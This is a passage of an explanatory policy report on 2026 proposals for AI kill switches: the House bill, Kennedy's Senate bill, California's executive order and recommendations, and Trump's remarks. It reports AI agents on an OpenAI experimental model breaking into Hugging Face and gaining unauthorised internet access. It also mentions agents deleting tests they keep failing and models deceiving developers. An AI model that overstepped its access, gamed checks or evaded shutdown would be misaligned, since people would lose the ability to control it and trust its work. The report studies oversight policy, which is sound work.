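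If the government won that argument, the secretary could have stopped the agents by ordering OpenAI to stop both models from producing output. But the secretary would first have needed to know whom to order. The attack on Hugging Face by an AI system was public knowledge from 16 July, but the company thought the attacker might be using a model that anyone can download. The first realistic date for an order was 20 July, a week after the main intrusion had ended.

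OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the jobs using the experimental model and until 25 July to stop all training and use of the model. An order might still have shortened this by a few days, and CISA's inspectors might have found the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

The duty to report incidents might have mattered more. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the 15 days began on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. But some of the warning signs in May came from training runs, which the exclusion for testing does not clearly cover. If the unauthorised internet access on 26 May counted as a loss of control, and if the team that noticed it had recognised it as one, a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the break-in. Both assumptions are generous, and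 OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board even in July.

OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring software it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The bill would not require such monitoring. A separate bipartisan proposal from the same week would have required independent security audits, which might have exposed the gap.

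| | Under the bill | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from models developed with over $100 million of computing power | Probably OpenAI |
| What is shut off | Anything from one account to a whole model | The experimental model and GPT-5.6 Sol, if they cost enough |
| Who may order it | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | The same, but realistically not before 20 July |
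| On what trigger | Resisting shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or serious unintended harm | Loss of control, unless the exclusion for testing applies |
| With what compulsion | Fines of up to $20 million a day and court action | None used; OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the experimental model without an order |

### The sponsors' case

Lieu mainly argued that the government had already shut down AI models and had done it badly. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's two best models offline. In an opinion article, Lieu anticipated the reply that this showed officials already had the tools they needed. He thought the episode proved his own point, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Officials had improvised with a trade law that Congress never designed for AI emergencies, and it left them no option between leaving the models alone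 and cutting off users worldwide.

Lieu had a good case for a clear procedure, but his bill would not obviously have helped in June. Under the bill, the secretary could not issue an emergency order until an incident had occurred. In June, the government feared what attackers might do with a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody has shown that the model had gone out of control, hidden anything or caused serious damage. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June shutdown and the July break-in, but neither clearly qualifies as an incident under the draft's wording. The bill would also leave the export laws as they are, so the Commerce Department could use them again.

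Moran, who says he favours AI's continued progress, spoke of stewardship and of ensuring that people can still control what they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, made a commercial argument, comparing a shutdown switch to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. He predicted that developers who could stop their agents would win customers in riskier markets. He may be right, but if customers valued the switch that much, developers would have good reason to build it without a law.

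Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, also backed the bill. ControlAI called it "a great step" but thought more was needed to address the risk of human extinction. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. The poll figure does not measure how voters would feel about losing a service they use at work.

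### Objections to the text

The definition of loss of control is the bill's weakest part. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix software, and the agent deletes the tests it keeps failing. The agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended, so on a literal reading this is a covered incident. OpenAI wrote that this general kind of cheating occurs in all current frontier models. Companies could have to report thousands of trivial cases to the government, and CISA might miss the serious one among them. An official looking for a reason to act against a company would also soon find one in these incidents.

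That second possibility worried conservatives as well as the industry's defenders. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The headline leaves out the bill's requirements for a formal finding, consultation and a proportionate response. But the secretary who gave the order would also hear the first appeal, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year, which a judge found to be retaliation, makes it reasonable to ask how an administration would use such a power against a company it disliked. Lieu could fairly answer that the administration had already taken Anthropic's models offline under an unpublished order, and that his bill would at least give a company a defined route to court.

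Other critics were more concerned about businesses that rely on a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that a shutdown order could interrupt their operations. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued that a switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that Congress should instead demand rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. The bill partly meets this objection by letting the secretary choose a milder measure and by requiring the company to warn its users. However, a warning helps a user such as a hospital only if the user has an alternative to switch to, which the bill does not guarantee.

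An opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, called the proposed switches another government "backdoor", the security term for a deliberate weakness that lets someone into a system. The comparison does not fit the bill's text well, because officials would not get access to the company's machines and company staff would carry out every order. A company can also already cut off a model on its own servers, but an intruder could still misuse the switch.

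The bill would also miss some of the systems that are hardest to stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. In its hypothetical example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into a hacking agent and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and feeds the firm false records. The original developer has no control over the agent or the machines. The bill would cover the developer, but the firm that could help would probably earn too little to be covered. The secretary could send the data centre an emergency order only if its operator was also a covered company.

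The bill may not cover open-weight models either, because a company that only publishes weights for others to download may not be offering an online service. Lieu told CNBC in August that advanced closed-weight models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks, which is a fair reason to regulate them first.

Frazier and Klaassen's general complaint is that nobody knows who would pull the switch, on what, or when. This applies only partly to the draft, which is clear about who would decide, fairly clear about what a company could have to turn off, and much less clear about when.

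### Trump, the White House and the bill's progress

The sponsors did not cite Trump's April remark in their announcement, although his agreement that there "should be" a kill switch was an obvious line to quote to Republicans. Lieu's office gave the June shutdown and the July break-in as reasons for the bill. A representative of the Future of Life Institute, whose president had praised the remark in April, also did not mention it in a long statement of support.

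Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on the incident and was monitoring it. The article did not give a White House position on the bill.

The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Foreign governments had grown wary after Washington suddenly restricted new models. Rubio's concern was America's power over its customers, and he may well have had no objection to a switch for a model that had gone out of control. Even so, a law that let one cabinet member turn off a model used around the world would have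 made the diplomats' task harder.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to get it "across the finish line this year", according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

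## The AI Emergency Button Act and the Senate's refusal to fast-track it

On the evening of 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to approve his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI developers to build a kill switch into their advanced models. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and a single objection was enough to block the request under the procedure Kennedy was using. Unlike the House's AI Kill Switch Act, Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to shut down a model, which is the most contested point, to the company that makes the model.

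### What Kennedy wanted companies to build

Kennedy said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Giella describes the required switch as a way for humans to shut the system down in an emergency.

The bill's scope depends on the meaning of "advanced". *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says the duty applies to companies' "superintelligent" models. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, so on that reading the bill might not yet apply to anything on the market. The agency's English report, which The Express Tribune carried, refers to advanced systems, which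 would include the leading models already on sale. Paul feared that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software. The House bill avoids some of this uncertainty by using dollar thresholds for computing power and revenue.

In Kennedy's summary, the duty also depends on selling a model, so a foreign developer with American customers would have to comply. That is an advantage over rules that apply only to companies based in the United States. But most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. A duty that depends on a sale would not cover such a model, and it might not cover open-weight models that developers give away.

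Kennedy said that developers, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating the switch, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes his plan the same way. Under the House bill, companies would also have to build a switch, but the homeland security secretary could order them to use it after certain kinds of incident.

The two bills therefore share only the aim of ensuring that companies can shut down their models. When the House bill came out, Rep. Lieu's office published a supporter's complaint that no law guaranteed that the companies building the most powerful models could shut them down. Kennedy's bill would address that complaint, but it would not settle what happens when a company can shut down a model and decides not to.

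That decision was central to both of the summer's main incidents. In June, OpenAI employees saw signs of what their agents were doing and concluded that they didn't need to stop the test. They could already stop it, so a law requiring that ability would have changed nothing. Earlier the same month, by David Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 after a partner found a way around its safeguards. Kennedy's bill would have left that choice with Anthropic too. The House bill might not have covered the Fable dispute either, but it would at least let an official overrule a company.

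Leaving the switch with companies has advantages. A company knows its own systems better than a cabinet secretary does, and it can act without waiting for a formal finding. An administration could not use the switch to punish a company it disliked, which was one of the main conservative worries about the House bill. Kennedy's version would also be much easier to reconcile with the administration's stated dislike of heavy regulation. But a company loses money and customers in a shutdown, so the person deciding has a reason to wait.

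If developers must have a switch, someone also needs to check that it works. The Express Tribune's report mentions no penalty, inspector or test for Kennedy's requirement. The House bill provides for audits and for fines of up to $20 million a day. Without similar provisions, a developer could satisfy Kennedy's requirement with a procedure that nobody has tried under pressure, and the public wouldn't know whether it worked until an emergency.

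### Why one senator could stop it

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure by which the Senate can pass a measure without a recorded vote. After a senator makes the request on the floor, the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and a single objection defeats the request.

The Senate routinely uses unanimous consent because its ordinary procedure is slow. Normally a committee studies a bill, and then the majority leader has to find floor time for it. Opponents can keep debating most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end the debate. Unanimous consent skips these steps, but it works only if no senator is willing to object publicly. Senators also use it for bills they expect someone to block, because an objection puts the opponent on record.

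Kennedy may have had some of each in mind. He told Everett and Gold beforehand that he was unsure whether anyone would object, and that his idea seemed the only one the Senate could manage soon. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) called the attempt a long shot. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy planned to introduce the measure the same day, which would have left no time for a hearing.

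### The exchange between Kennedy and Paul

Kennedy argued that people must keep the ability to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. He warned that, in the worst case, a model could operate beyond effective human control. He said he wanted to "strike a balance between innovation and public safety".

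Paul replied that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it, and that acting in haste could kill innovation. He also thought the mandate was open-ended, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?"

The next day he told reporters that AI was "so pervasive" in the economy that Congress should hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it. He said it would be "crazy" for senators to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day.

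Paul's example about doctors is weaker than it sounds. According to Kennedy's summary, the duty falls on whoever sells an advanced model, so a doctor who buys a prescription program would not have to build a switch. The program's maker might have to, depending on how the bill treats products based on someone else's model. For a simple program that runs on its maker's servers, the switch would cost very little, because the maker can already turn those servers off.

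A better objection, which critics also raised against the House bill, is that a prescription program may stop working when a developer shuts down the leading model it depends on. Legislators usually work through such problems in a committee hearing, and Kennedy's bill had not had one.

Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, so he was not rejecting kill switches in principle. Kennedy turned the proposal down, arguing that another congressional study could cause further delay.

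Kennedy had some reason to be impatient. Three years earlier, according to Fox News, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives to outline a plan for AI. Congress had passed no safeguards for AI development since then. Kennedy and Paul offered a choice between passing a new bill that evening and starting a study, but a committee could also have examined the bill, settled which models it covered and sent it back to the floor.

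### What the objection decided

Many reports made the result sound more final than it was. Touchberry's (2026) headline was *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, and The Express Tribune and Giella both wrote that the Senate had blocked the bill. The Senate did not vote on it. Paul blocked Kennedy's request to fast-track the bill, and the other 98 senators did not have to take a position. Kennedy could repeat the request or try to move the bill through a committee.

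Even if Paul had not objected, the House would still have had to pass the bill and Trump would have had to decide whether to sign it. Trump had agreed in April that there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. Kennedy's bill would have been a good test of how much he meant by that, because it had a Republican sponsor and gave officials no new power to shut down a company's model.

There is also no sign that the April remark had won over Republican senators. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," Kennedy told Fox News. He knew his colleagues well, but he had just lost an argument with one of them and was unlikely to judge them generously. If he was right, the bill would also have struggled in an ordinary vote.

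The Express Tribune's account of the exchange does not mention Kennedy citing Trump's remark, but it is a short report, not a transcript, so he may have done so in passing. The reason he gave was the danger of losing control of self-improving AI, which Trump and Bartiromo had not discussed.

Kennedy's bill came five months after Trump's interview, and its timing suggests more recent causes as well. Fox News links the anxiety in the Senate to reports of AI agents acting on their own. According to Giella, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after the July break-in and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On Saturday 12 September, four days before Kennedy's request, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support.

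### The other bills

Kennedy was competing with several other proposals, most of them more ambitious than his.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already introduced a bipartisan bill that Stanciuc describes as covering national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. It may be the bill that the tracking site Legisletter lists as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Everett and Gold name Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, among the few senators still trying to act before the elections.

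A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. If the ban worked, nobody would need an off switch for a superintelligent system. But the department would have to recognise that a company was close to building such a system before it was finished, which is harder than checking that a model on sale has an off switch.

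A group of senators was also negotiating a broader law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft looks like a trade in which supporters of regulation would get a federal power that Trump's June order had disclaimed, and the industry would get the preemption that the Senate had voted down 99–1 in 2025. A power to block a model is most useful before release, while the switches in Kennedy's bill and the House bill are mainly for models already running.

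Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. It would direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to write standards and guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, and monitoring them in real time. It would also let people grant and revoke an agent's access to a system. This bill is the closest of the federal bills to the question Bartiromo asked, because it deals with agents rather than the models behind them. But NIST's standards are normally voluntary, so companies wouldn't have to follow them unless another law required it.

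The AI Incident Reporting Act, as its title indicates, is about telling the authorities when something goes wrong. Reporting alone does not stop a system. The Alliance for Secure AI backs both this act and the House kill-switch bill, and wanted Congress to pass them together.

| | Kennedy's bill | The Senate negotiators' draft | Sanders's bill | The Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies selling advanced models in the United States | AI companies | Anyone trying to build superintelligence | NIST, which would write the standards |
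| What is shut off | The model | Models that the government considers unsafe | Superintelligence, before anyone builds it | An agent's access to other systems |
| Who may order it | The company | The federal government | Congress, through the ban itself | The people who control the agent's access |
| On what trigger | An emergency, such as a model out of control | A finding that a model is unsafe | None needed; the ban is permanent | Not specified in Giella's account |
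| With what compulsion | A legal duty to have the switch; no reported penalty | A duty of care and a power to block models | A ban policed by a new department | None reported for companies |

### Why senators expected nothing before the midterms

Shutt (2026), in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, reported on 14 September that both chambers were back only briefly before members returned to campaigning until mid-November.

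When the Associated Press canvassed Congress that week, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business that included election security and a budget, then asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Congress had still not acted after the July break-in, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, blamed institutional habit, saying "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

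Consensus was also hard to reach while Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators had little to gain from a vote that might annoy both him and the industry a few weeks before an election.

But the industry was less of an obstacle than usual, since some of its best-known executives were asking for restraint. Rahm Emanuel, once chief of staff to President Barack Obama, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation in this way. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI, but warned that they might not do it quickly. This general willingness was not enough to produce a law because senators disagreed on the approach. One wanted an off switch, another wanted a ban, and a third wanted to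 study the question first.

Some House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by 28 September, as the Senate began its last week before the elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on consumers' electricity bills. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the elections.

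### After the Democratic victory

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November. Their majorities take over when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Until then, the current Congress can still pass laws in a lame-duck session.

In September, Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably still impossible in the lame-duck session. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, reported that Congress and California had both put forward emergency-shutdown proposals within one week. None was law. The post criticized the proposals for leaving their triggers undefined and not ensuring that anyone had tested the controls. The bills from the summer and September had much the same gaps.

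Congress was also dealing with a series of technical failures that disrupted email, air travel and banking. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had investigated and found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. On 18 November he testified to the House Homeland Security Committee alongside Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, who could order shutdowns if the House kill-switch bill became law. Giella reports that the outages increased concern about how vulnerable institutions had become as AI spread. The outages are weak evidence for a kill switch, though, because officials did not trace them to an AI system that somebody needed to stop.

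Kennedy's bill, like the House one, will lapse when the old Congress ends unless it becomes law first. The new Democratic leaders will choose which bills reach the floor, but in the Senate they will normally need 60 votes to end debate, which will require some Republican support. Kennedy's support for a company-run switch could be useful to them, although many Democrats may want the government to have a say in when companies use it.

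They will also need Trump's signature or the two-thirds vote in each chamber required to override a veto. Before the elections, he said that if Republicans lost their majority he would become "Mr. Veto" and refuse to approve legislation led by Democrats. Giella suggests that he might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects where the parties have common ground. Trump would have some difficulty explaining a veto of a modest kill-switch bill after his answer to Bartiromo, though that answer does not oblige him to sign anything.

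Supporters of regulation saw the result as a mandate. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that people had called it the "AI election" for a reason and cited his group's poll, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety. The poll does not show that AI decided the result, because voters can want such candidates and still base their choice on prices or the war with Iran. In December, Smith (2026) was more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. She thought the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state AI laws.

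## California's kill-switch order and the conflict over state AI law

On 18 September 2026, two days after Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's request in the Senate, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order telling a state agency to advise him within two months on possible changes to California law, including a requirement that frontier models have a "kill switch". The order did not require any company to build one. The agency went further than he had asked and recommended that the state itself be able to order a shutdown.

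### An instruction to one agency

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom gave three instructions to the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's administration. Two of them speed up the implementation of laws he had signed earlier that month. Senate Bill 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI models for safety risks, and the agency must publish its rules for applicants by 1 May 2027. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with a deadline of 1 December 2027.

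The third instruction, the one that made the news, required the agency to send Newsom recommendations by 16 November 2026 on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amending state law in at least four ways. One was to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent verification organisation check continually that it works. The others were to place such organisations inside the largest developers' laboratories, to require independent verification of the safety documents that companies already file, and to widen the list of incidents that companies must report.

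Newsom used a governor's ordinary authority over the executive branch, putting no duty on AI companies and setting no penalty. He could have tried to reach some of them through state purchasing, as he had in March with the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). That order directed two departments to develop certifications for AI vendors seeking state contracts, according to R Street's *California’s AI Contradiction*. Adding a shutdown clause to those contracts would have required the vendors' agreement but perhaps no new law. The clause would not have covered developers that sold nothing to the state.

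News outlets disagreed about what Newsom had done. *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026) suggests a binding rule. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) was closer to the order's text, as was CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, which says the order "does not require a shutoff yet".

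Newsom's staff contributed to the confusion. Their press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), announced that he was advancing "the creation of an AI kill switch". They also wrote that outside bodies might "write safety plans" for AI companies, but under the order those bodies only check plans the companies have written.

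The continual checking is an improvement on the House bill, which doesn't require it. But California has no certified organisations to do the checking yet. If the legislature required a verified switch in January 2027, there might be nobody to verify it for months, because the agency has until May just to publish the application rules.

### The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024

Newsom had vetoed a kill-switch bill two years earlier. The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, in August 2024. It would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The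 definition did not cover copies that other people controlled.

The California bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to have a way to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. It covered training runs, which the 2026 House draft leaves out.

The developer would normally have decided whether to shut down, and would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a safety plan. The state attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

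Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected to basing rules on a model's size and cost, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous and the rules could give the public a "false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI was developing. None of these objections concerned the ability to turn a model off.

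The same day, the governor signed a narrower bill that expanded the state emergency office's work on AI threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024). He also enlisted academic experts, whose report came out in June 2025.

In the 2026 order, Newsom justified his renewed interest by citing recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and of apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. He added that some industry leaders were inviting stricter rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) called his renewed interest a "change of tune" in response to growing public alarm, and described Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028.

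His two positions are easier to reconcile than that phrase implies. He had asked for evidence in 2024, the incidents of 2026 provided some, and he again consulted experts before proposing a law. But his objection to singling out the largest models is harder to reconcile with the order, which focuses on frontier models and large developers. An ambitious governor would also have had reason to act on public alarm whether or not the evidence had changed.

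R Street, a free-market think tank, had already accused Newsom of issuing the March purchasing order without the analytical foundation he had earlier demanded. The September order is less open to that charge because it began with a question about feasibility. But the experts had little time to answer it. Newsom named them on 23 September, less than eight weeks before the deadline, while the group he convened in 2024 had taken until the following June.

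### What SB 53 already requires

The earlier experts' work led to Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public may learn little from them.

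SB 53 does not require developers to build a kill switch, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown. But if a large developer says in its framework that it will stop a model in certain circumstances and then fails to do so, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer count separately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack was not a reportable loss of control. Newsom's staff cited it as an example of what a revised definition should include.

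In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Ziosi (2026) writes that how California enforces these rules has consequences for AI governance across the United States and abroad. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, so few of the leading American developers can ignore its law.

### From a company's switch to a state's power

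On 18 November Newsom released the agency's recommendations in Washington. He had four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises what they and the agency proposed. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In September, Newsom had asked only whether companies should have a switch and had not specified who would decide to use it.

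The agency also wanted the state to set minimum standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Covering every company addresses Newsom's earlier concern about dangerous small models, but it could burden companies with low-risk products unless the standards vary with risk.

Another proposed power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Kennedy had warned about in the Senate. The *Newsom* page on the campaign site AI Special Session quotes the agency as advising against an immediate cap. The campaigners disagreed because they feared it might be too late to act once the danger was clear.

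| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Newsom's September 2026 order | The November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of very expensive models; operators of large computing clusters | The Government Operations Agency | AI companies, if the legislature agrees |
| What is shut off | Training, the model and modified versions the developer controls | Nothing; the proposal to be studied concerns frontier models | Dangerous AI models |
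| Who may order it | Normally the developer | Nobody | The state; Newsom's announcement does not name an official |
| On what trigger | Conditions in the developer's safety plan | None | An emergency, which the announcement does not define |
| With what compulsion | Lawsuits and penalties tied to the cost of training | None for companies | Not stated in the announcement |

### Whether a president can override California

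Newsom's September order gave federal lawyers little to challenge, because a governor is entitled to ask his own staff for advice. A California law letting the state shut down models would be much easier to challenge.

Under the US Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. A president's order is neither, so it cannot normally displace a state law by itself. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to review the cases of Mexican prisoners after an international court ruled in their favour. The justices held that he could not make Texas comply without Congress.

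There are exceptions. A president can carry out a statute that already overrides state law, and a federal agency can issue overriding rules if Congress has given it the power. Presidents also have more room in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with other countries. Trump's lawyers might cite that case and argue that AI is a contest with China, but they would probably need something more specific than a general wish to stay ahead.

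These limits explain why Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relied on lawsuits and federal grants. California Governor Newsom attacked the order the same day in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), accusing Trump and David Sacks of "running a con". He said the order was "seeking to preempt" state laws, but SB 53 took effect three weeks later and was still in force in December 2026.

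If California did adopt a shutdown power, the Justice Department could argue that it unduly burdened interstate commerce, because a decision made in Sacramento might cut off a model's users nationwide. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But those rules applied only to pork sold in California, while a full shutdown would also stop sales everywhere else. An order to stop serving only Californians would be easier to defend, but it would do little to contain a rogue agent.

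States generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. If the Pentagon were using a model, California might therefore be able to stop the model's commercial service but still have to leave the military's copy running.

Congress could settle most of this conflict by passing a national AI law that overrides state laws. The administration requested such a law in March 2026, and the Senate negotiators' draft would also override the states. Newsom wanted Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would let every state pass stricter laws.

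### Newsom's criticism of Trump

Newsom presented his order as a response to federal neglect. In the September press release, his staff wrote that Trump and Congress were "asleep at the wheel" and that the federal government had "done nothing" about the summer's incidents. They were right that no federal law required companies to report such incidents, but "nothing" was an exaggeration. The administration had by then set up its voluntary testing scheme, though it had designed it before the Hugging Face attack.

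Newsom named his advisers in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), where he accused Trump of favouring "superficial solutions". In a November announcement, he claimed that Trump "shrugs his shoulders" and lets the companies regulate themselves. Neither announcement mentions a reply from the White House. Kuang reports that Trump had called demands for a slowdown in AI development a "conspiracy", but he was responding to demands from the industry and its critics, not to Newsom's order.

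Newsom's stated reasons for the order were the recent incidents and the lack of federal action. The order does not refer to Trump's remark in the April interview, though it would have supported Newsom's accusation that the president had failed to act.

### The position in December 2026

The recommendations cannot bind companies unless the legislature turns them into law. Newsom could call lawmakers back for a special session, which he had suggested the day before he signed the order. On 23 November he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

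Newsom then looked for something he could do alone. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that he was planning another executive order to help agencies prepare for AI safety laws that the legislature had not yet passed. Agencies could recruit technical staff and draft procedures in the meantime, but they could not fine a company or shut down a model under those laws before they passed.

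Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

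## Trump's September statements, the "Super Intelligence" order and the company accord

In April, Trump said that there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. By September he was saying that people would always have a way to stop AI systems, and that he was enough protection against a rogue one. On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety agreement with six technology companies and an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The order concerns terminology, and no published account of the agreement mentions a kill switch.

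### From "should be" to "always"

In the second week of September, several Anthropic researchers warned that AI systems acting outside human control could destroy humanity. Trump sounded much less worried in a remark that Axios reported on 10 September, saying that we "always have something to stop them". He called the device "a little gear" and imagined somebody using it on a machine: "I really don't like that robot."

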